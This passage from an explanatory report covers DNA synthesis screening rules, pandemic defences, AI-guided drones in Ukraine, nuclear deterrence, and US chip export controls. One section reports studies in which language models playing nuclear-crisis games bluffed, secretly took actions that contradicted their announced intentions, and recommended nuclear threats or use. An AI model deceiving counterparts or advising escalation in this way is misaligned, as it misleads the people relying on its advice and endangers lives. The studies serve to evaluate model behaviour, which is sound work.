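Critics replied that the test was unrealistic, because the buyers had real links to biosecurity research and a customer check could reasonably have cleared them. The companies had also broken no law. This is a fair defence of a company that noticed the sequence, looked into the buyer and decided to sell, but a weaker one for the industry as a whole, since only one company is known to have asked for the approval that would have settled the question. The result applies to screening in 2023, before the software improved and the rules changed.

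### The law in December 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 screening rules with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers have to do the following:

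- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers and report orders that raise unresolved concerns
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make DNA in-house. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. NIST will test suppliers and their software, whereas the earlier rules let suppliers vouch for themselves. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

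The biggest gap is that the policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to these customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Esvelt hopes suppliers will screen everyone, since many serve both federally and privately funded customers. He also considers some of the wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older benchtop machines remain in use and that biologists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. These comments appear in a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which adds that NIST may not get enough money for its new duties.

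Only Congress can extend the rules to every seller. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, as The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse if they are still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the next Congress to pass a combined version.

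Compulsory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that already screen want competitors to bear the same cost. AI companies also have an interest, because screening puts some of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry. Their interest doesn't justify rejecting compulsory screening, but it is a reason not to accept screening as a substitute for safeguards on AI models.

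Europe has fewer screening rules in force. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening in the EU, but it will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. This would work best for large exporters and would have almost no effect on suppliers that sell only in their own country.

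By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% of suppliers screen and that each of them stops a dangerous order 90% of the time. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would be stopped 72% of the time and might attract police attention, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never be stopped. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants buyers to be unsure which suppliers screen. For the same reason, a law covering every supplier would help more than better software at those that already screen.

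### Defences after a release

If prevention fails, the number of deaths depends mainly on how soon defenders can slow the spread. Suppose infections double every four days. Ten infections would become about 10 million in 80 days if nobody changed their behaviour. If defenders noticed the outbreak a week earlier, they could start responding with less than a third as many people infected.

**Early detection.** Wastewater can reveal an outbreak before doctors report it, because infected people shed virus whether or not they see a doctor. *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (Peccia et al., 2020) studied a COVID-19 outbreak in Connecticut. The signal in sewage sludge came 6 to 8 days before test results were reported, but only 0 to 2 days before patients gave the samples for those tests, so most of the gain came from avoiding reporting delays. The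 researchers also knew which virus to look for. To find an unknown one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, and more people must be infected before the virus stands out from the rest.

**Air disinfection.** Filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate airborne microbes of almost any kind, so they can work before anyone has identified the disease. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested lamps whose light barely penetrates skin. The lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98% within five minutes, even as the researchers kept releasing more into the room. Results in ordinary buildings are weaker. A randomised trial of germicidal lamps in Australian care homes (Shoubridge and colleagues, 2025) found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure.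 People also catch infections at close range and in rooms without lamps. Installing lamps across a country would take years, so they have to be in place before an outbreak.

**Protective equipment.** A respirator works as soon as someone puts it on. An N95, the standard American type, filters out at least 95% of the hardest particles to catch, and US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one reduces the particles its wearer inhales by 90%. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held well under 1% of the 3.5 billion N95s that officials estimated a severe pandemic could require in a year. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would let a stockpile of the same size protect more people, because each one can last a worker for months.

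**Fast vaccines.** Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna, an American company, settled the design of its vaccine two days later and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. The UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. That was the fastest development of a new vaccine in history, helped by years of research on related coronaviruses, but well over a million people had already died. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants to reduce the time to 100 days, which would still be too late to prevent the first wave in the example above.

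AI could do little to shorten those 326 days by designing vaccines faster, because design took only two days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. AI might help plan the trials and run the factories, and it could design candidate vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak. But people still need time to develop immunity, and a trial has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the disease.

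### Whether biology favours the attacker

AI mostly speeds up the parts of vaccine development that were already fast. If vaccines are the main defence, this supports Amodei's view that a contagious agent gives the attacker the advantage.

His argument is less convincing for clean air and respirators, which work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. They also don't have to prevent every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once defenders prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Suppose cleaner air halved transmission and respirators halved what remained. Each infected person would then infect 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak would die out without a vaccine. Either measure alone would leave that average at 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing. Both halvings are assumptions, and the Australian trial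 suggests that the first would be hard to achieve.

The argument also depends on contagion. A toxin, or a bacterium such as anthrax that rarely passes between people, can kill many people where it is released but does not spread across a continent. Defending against it is a smaller problem, closer to defending against a chemical attack.

For contagious agents, attackers have the advantage today, largely because governments have not built the defences that work fastest. Better AI could increase that advantage within months, while equipping buildings and stocking warehouses takes years. Gronvall therefore argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness alongside DNA screening. This spending would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on how likely an attack is.

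## Autonomous drones: the war in Ukraine and what expert AI labour would add

Drones are among the main weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine, now in its fifth year, and both armies use AI to guide some of them. The AI on board is usually a small program that recognises and follows vehicles, far simpler than an AI that could do expert-level digital work. But it already does part of a soldier's job, and the war shows which parts of drone warfare better software can and can't improve.

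Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million small first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, which pilots steer by watching the camera feed through goggles, and Ukrainian forces were using over 200,000 drones a month. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes. The true share is uncertain, since Molloy attributes most casualties to drones in one passage and to artillery in another.

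### What the drones do by themselves

Most of the automation is a response to jamming. An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and many long-range drones need satellite navigation. The enemy can drown out both with radio noise. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, which jammers can't affect. By January 2026 such drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. But the cable is heavy and catches on trees, and a person still does all the flying. The other solution is to have software take over some of the pilot's work.

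Navigation is one part of that work. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays an interview in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses operations for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains that some drones find their way by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. People still plan the route. One of Molloy's interviewees considers route planning more important than the drone itself on long missions, because someone has to find a safe corridor through the terrain and air defences.

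Automation is most common in the final approach. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. According to Trench Art, short-range drones got this ability on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range drones in 2026.

CSIS, an American research institute, published the most widely cited hit rates in March 2025 in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so Ukrainian forces could send one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These rates are estimates from interviews with officers and manufacturers, and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only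 drones and ground robots*, one guidance module costs $50 to $100, which is little compared with the price of the seven drones it could save.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* describes a more recent test with clearer criteria. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. A single pass is weak evidence of reliability, because a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. Six passes are stronger evidence, because if all seven drones were only that good, six or more would pass just one time in 16. The ministry also reports that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, but does not say how many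 there were.

Accounts differ on who selects the targets. The ministry maintains that a human decides on every strike. But Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, says in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can launch hundreds of drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them". The article is about the Hornet, which Zhluktenko says stays in contact with its operator by satellite and guides itself when a steep dive breaks the connection.

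Both accounts may be true, but of different missions. If a Hornet attacks whatever military vehicle it finds, the last human decision is to launch it into an area. It would then be a fully autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.

Russia may also have weapons that can attack without an operator. An investigation by the Ukrainian news site AIN, relayed by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, found that some Russian drones and missiles can find, select and strike targets on their own. They run on small computers that cost about $100. Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, but the reports don't establish whether the drones chose their targets or were guided to fixed locations. CSIS found in 2025 that deployed systems did not usually find, select and strike targets without human help.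 That may no longer be true, but there is still little evidence of how often they do so.

Coordination between drones was the least developed function. In a true swarm, the drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together, so launching hundreds at once is not enough. CSIS found only small experiments with swarming in 2025. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely.

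### Whether defences keep pace

Jamming is an attractive defence because one jammer can stop every vulnerable drone in an area. Fibre-optic cables and automatic guidance take that advantage away, so defenders have to destroy drones individually. This is why soldiers at the front have started carrying hunting shotguns. Molloy's interviewees describe fibre-optic drones flying down corridors and into basements that used to be safe.

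Ukraine has done better at protecting its cities, largely because of interceptors, small drones that ram or shoot down other drones. Each costs between $1,000 and $5,000, while an air defence missile can cost millions. The Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia launches at cities, costs about $35,000, so even three of the most expensive interceptors cost less than one Shahed. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and was receiving about 1,500 a day in early 2026. In May 2026, its defences stopped 92% of Shahed-type drones.

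Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which now fly at 500–600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). It also reports that some Russian attack drones carry their own jammers. The Ukrainian Air Force said it had stopped 29 of 36 jet-powered drones (81%) and 47 of the other 52 (90%) on the night of 2–3 December, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets* (2026). Several drones were still in the air at the time of the count, and a gap this wide between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in five. If 81% is typical for jets, though, the share getting through has more than doubled since May, from 8% to 19%. The previous day's strikes across Ukraine, which included jet-powered drones, killed at least 24 people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds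 of drones* (2026).

Automation may help defenders catch up, since a human pilot has little time to react to a faster target. In June, Fedorov described an interceptor that Ukraine had just used to shoot down a Shahed. The operator selects a target with one click, and the drone flies to it and guides itself in. But interceptors still need radar to find targets in darkness or fog, and one of Molloy's interviewees says fully autonomous interceptors are not ready.

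Neither side keeps an advantage for long. Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones within a week of an expert identifying them. An interviewee in Kirichenko's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* sees "rough parity" between the two countries. Defences have roughly kept pace with slow drones over cities but have fallen behind at the front. It is too early to judge how well they will cope with jet-powered drones.

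### What expert labour would add

Amodei imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI controlling each one locally and an even more powerful AI directing them all. He thinks such a swarm could be an unbeatable army. He also expects AI to help design better drones, build them faster and protect them from electronic attack, but doesn't estimate how much it would help.

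AI could write drone guidance software, design airframes and study footage of failed attacks. Ukrainian manufacturers take four to six weeks to make a major change to a long-range drone. Suppose desk work takes two weeks of a six-week cycle, and building and flight-testing take the other four. If AI did the desk work a hundred times faster than people, the cycle would take just over four weeks, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Better simulations could replace some flights, but someone would still have to test the drone against real jammers and in bad weather.

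The computer on board is another limit. Ukrainian companies train small models because the drones carry cheap chips with little computing power. A $100 computer cannot run anything like powerful AI, so for the foreseeable future an expert-level system would work in a datacentre, training and improving the small models that run on the drones.

AI could also plan drone factories better, but it could not supply the parts they lack. Molloy reports an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors and processors. Russia also depends on foreign parts. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign electronic components in that drone. At Ukraine's 2025 rate of 4.5 million FPV drones a year, making a billion would take over 220 years. Producing billions would require a vast expansion of mines, parts factories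 and assembly lines.

AI could also make drones harder to jam by choosing radio frequencies better and reducing their reliance on radio. But drones without a radio link would still need good visibility. In November 2025, dense fog hid a Russian column near Pokrovsk that Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed. Cold weather also drains batteries and ices propellers.

Extra labour would help soonest in intelligence analysis, because the work is already digital. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in some analysis of sound and text, a figure that probably refers to sorting and transcription. Expert-level AI could also infer a unit's location and intentions from thousands of small clues. It would still depend on what sensors record. An army can hide underground, stay silent or put out decoys, and a good deception can mislead even skilled analysts.

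The biggest change would be in how people command large groups of drones. If one person could direct ten drones instead of one, a shortage of pilots would matter much less, and the enemy, which now often targets pilots first, would have fewer of them to kill. But a swarm would need reliable communication between its drones, which jamming can interrupt, and each drone would still land or crash when its battery ran out. People or ground robots would also have to recharge and rearm the drones and hold any captured ground.

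Expert-level AI labour would improve targeting, adaptation and command well before it multiplied the number of drones. A country with large factories would gain more from this labour than one with only datacentres. Even without more drones, the improvement could be decisive. Raising the drones' success rate from 15% to 75% would increase successful strikes as much as building five times as many drones.

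### The case for and against

The best argument for these weapons is that they help a smaller country defend itself. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders consider it necessary to replace soldiers with machines. Robots already carry supplies and evacuate the wounded along roads where drones would kill a driver. Amodei thinks drones would be just as important in defending Taiwan. But attackers can use the same technology, as Russia's strikes on Kyiv show, so the argument is stronger against a democracy giving up these weapons alone than against limits that bind every country.

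The most immediate objection to autonomous drones is that they make errors. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites the military analyst Rob Lee, who says that automatic target recognition still makes many mistakes. How much harm these mistakes do depends on where the drone is searching. Suppose the software recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. On a road with 50 civilian lorries for every military one, slightly more than half of the lorries it identified as military would be civilian. The same software would do much less harm on a stretch of front that civilians had left. Distance adds to the risk, and an expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could go wrong and endanger civilians or its own side.

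Escalation at machine speed is mainly a danger between countries that are not yet at war. If two navies had autonomous weapons facing each other, a false alarm on one ship could start a battle before either captain understood what was happening. Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped cause a sudden crash, most of which reversed within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading and cancel trades, but a missile strike is irreversible. An accidental battle of this kind is still hypothetical, and the war in Ukraine provides little evidence about it because the two sides are already fighting a full-scale war.

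Amodei mainly fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". A handful of people might control an army of drones, with no human soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. He therefore suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly. The drones of 2026 still need thousands of pilots, mechanics and planners, so this danger is less immediate than the danger of errors. But every improvement that lets one operator control more drones, including the improvements Ukraine needs most, brings it closer.

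### The rules

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to them as to any weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. This makes it hard to carry out those duties and to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

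The US Defense Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

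The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander's decision to send a weapon into a particular area may count as enough human judgement. Drones that only pursue a target chosen by an operator, like most of Ukraine's AI-guided ones, count as semi-autonomous. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack need no senior review, and the department can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. Anthropic's contract dispute with the department was partly about how far an AI company may set stricter limits.

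The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. At its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) adds that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

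Early on 21 November, the delegates settled on a compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This goes further than the previous decade of discussion, because the group must produce a text. But the countries that objected in November can object again in 2028.

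Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines, which inspectors can count, because a software update could remove the need for human approval without changing how a drone looks.

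The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a narrower ban that covers autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. This would allow interceptors, which attack other machines, and could allow drones that target military vehicles away from civilians. Ukraine could keep much of what it needs for its defence, but the drones that a government could most easily use against a crowd would be banned.

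## Power over other states: nuclear deterrence and chip export controls

Drones are only one way better AI could give a country power over others. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this, and the main defence he proposes is limiting exports of computer chips.

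### How a lead could become decisive

The virtual geniuses in Amodei's example could work on strategy, intelligence, cyber operations and weapons research at once. AI agents have already broken into hundreds of organisations, and armies use AI to sort intelligence, but there is little public evidence that AI can plan a war or invent a weapon better than specialists.

A lead might then grow, because AI helps build the next AI. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is evidence that this feedback has begun. But a follower can use AI in its research too. If the rate of progress doubles every year and the follower takes the same path six months later, the follower stays six months behind, but the gap in capability doubles every year.

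Amodei fears something worse, a "runaway advantage" that leaves the follower unable to catch up. For that to happen, something would also have to stop the follower from copying the leader's methods or getting enough chips. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trail the leading ones by 4 to 6 months. A three-year lead would be at least six times as long.

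The last step, from better AI to victory, is mostly conjecture. A country can lead in AI but lack the factories to use its lead. Ukraine, for example, has good drone software but still depends on China for magnets and motors. Cyber operations don't need factories, so a short lead in AI is most likely to matter there.

### Whether nuclear weapons would prevent conquest

A government with nuclear weapons can threaten an invader with them, however good the invader's AI is. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack and the government would use them. Amodei is not confident that nuclear deterrence would still work against powerful AI. He suggests that such AI might find and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches.

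Submarines are the hardest target. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a searcher has tens of millions of square miles of ocean to cover, and that seawater is almost opaque to radar. Navies therefore rely mostly on sound. AI could pick out fainter sounds from background noise, but only if those sounds reach a sensor.

An attacker would also have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same time. If a country had ten at sea and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, at least one would survive about 65% of the time. A single American submarine can carry 20 missiles. This calculation assumes each submarine's chance of being destroyed is independent, but a breakthrough in sensors might expose all ten together. Britain and France are more vulnerable because they often have only one missile submarine each on patrol.

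Missiles on lorries are easier to find. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that new technology was already making the United States and other countries better able to attack mobile nuclear forces. Better image analysis by AI would help an attacker find the missiles, but their owner could also use AI to plan decoys and movements.

Manipulating the operators is the most speculative of Amodei's suggestions. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to stop nearly every crew from firing, since one submarine could destroy many cities. Confusing the few leaders who can order a launch might be easier, but an attacker could hardly count on them to stay confused once missiles had landed.

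Warning satellites are a more realistic target, and the United States is trying to make them and its other nuclear communications harder to disable. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes an American general who asks how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if the system were spread across 400. Adding satellites helps less against hackers, who might disable many through shared software. However, a country needs early warning mainly to launch its land-based missiles before they are hit. A submarine can retaliate afterwards if its orders get through.

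An attack on warning systems could also start the nuclear war that the attacker wants to avoid. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* quotes the specialists Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, who warn that cyber threats make nuclear use more likely through false warnings, miscalculation or unauthorised launches. A government whose warning satellites suddenly failed might assume that missiles were coming. Amodei makes the related point that countries may behave more dangerously if they disagree about whether deterrence still works.

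On this evidence, even a country with powerful AI would take an enormous risk by trying to disarm a large nuclear power. Amodei's better reply is that an attacker might not need to defeat the weapons. It might win through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense, or it might invade with drones and bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war in response. Nuclear powers have been invaded before without using nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. But neither invasion threatened the survival of the country attacked, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to outright conquest.

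### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also change a nuclear crisis through the advice it gives. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist named after the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman. Two studies from 2026 tested what choices existing models make.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

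The models bluffed, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit.

Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the win rates are imprecise. The rules also encouraged escalation, because every game ended with a winner and random accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. AI models played both sides, so the games can't show whether a human leader would have followed their advice.

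*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country asking for advice and the description of the danger. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

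The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, nearly always the threat rather than the use of nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Choosing at random would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time, so all eight models showed some restraint. But they were inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

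These models may look calmer than Payne's because a single multiple-choice question involves no opponent who can retaliate. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against, so their results measure the models' tendencies rather than their skill. Both studies used models that are now old. The studies give good reason not to rely on one answer from one model in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about what a far more capable strategist would advise.

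### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think states will try to stop a rival's AI before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

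Under MAIM, a country that saw a rival trying to build AI far beyond human ability would first sabotage the project secretly, for instance by corrupting a model's training. If that failed, it could attack openly with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb the datacentre. Since each side would expect this response, neither would try to build such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already have the means and motive to carry out these attacks, and should make the resulting stand-off as stable as possible. They deny that they advocate the attacks themselves.

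The criticisms mostly concern whether the threat would work:

- **Red lines.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side must know which activity would provoke an attack and be able to see when a rival is doing it. A missile launch is obvious, whereas a model improves gradually inside an ordinary-looking datacentre.
- **Security.** The same work notes that AI projects would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not enough to keep out rival states. A company can't easily aim for that level.
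- **Escalation.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that MAIM could slow a race. But if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which it considers dangerously unstable.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. The risk of sabotage is still a problem for anyone who hopes to win safely by being first, because a rival has the most reason to attack just before the lead becomes decisive.

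### Why chips limit both training and copies

Amodei prefers to deny China the means of building powerful AI, and calls blocking exports of chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single action available. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Each running copy also needs chips, with enough fast memory to hold the model and its work in progress. A country with a stolen or open-weight model would therefore still need chips to run it, even though it would not have to train it.

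The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2026, according to the German investor page *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that eight such chips could run 20 copies of a model. China could run about 4 million copies if it used the chips for nothing else, and about 3 million with a quarter fewer chips. On these assumptions, export controls would not keep China from having a "country of geniuses" once it had the model, but they would leave it with fewer copies than its rival and fewer chips for training the next model.

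### What US rules allow in December 2026

The United States first restricted advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies could therefore rent computing power from datacentres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. This remote access supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to an IFP estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

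In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, then its second-best chip, in return for a 25% fee. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites an IFP estimate that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the best chip previously allowed. A January 2026 rule then required officials to consider each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it.

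The government closed much of the remote-access loophole on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the new rule, which also covers chips that foreign datacentres have already installed. The main restrictions are now as follows:

| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selling China Nvidia's newest chips (Blackwell and Rubin) | Forbidden |
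| Selling China the H200 and similar older chips | Needs a licence, which officials consider case by case |
| Giving a Chinese company remote access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power | Needs a licence, with exceptions for some commercial uses such as shopping recommendations |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence |

Datacentres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The Commerce Department also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) mocks this claim, which would surprise many companies that thought they were obeying the law.

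### How many chips have reached China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that the sellers had asked to ship. The 879,000 is the largest published figure, but it covers approvals rather than deliveries. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. If all 879,000 had arrived, they would have equalled at least half of China's estimated total, since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

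Few of the chips seem to have arrived in China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. In *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Mathur (2026) notes that the disclosure marks several of the largest orders as "not shipped". China's government was partly responsible. It told some companies that it would approve purchases only in special circumstances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

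Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips, or 4% of China's estimated total. These are allegations, and they cover only one group, so the full number could be much larger.

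Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December he conceded to a Senate committee that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips. The company now requires foreign firms that rent out AI computing power to use software that checks each chip's location, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Such checks could expose a server moved to China, but not a Chinese customer using a server in Malaysia through a false company.

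### The effect on Chinese models

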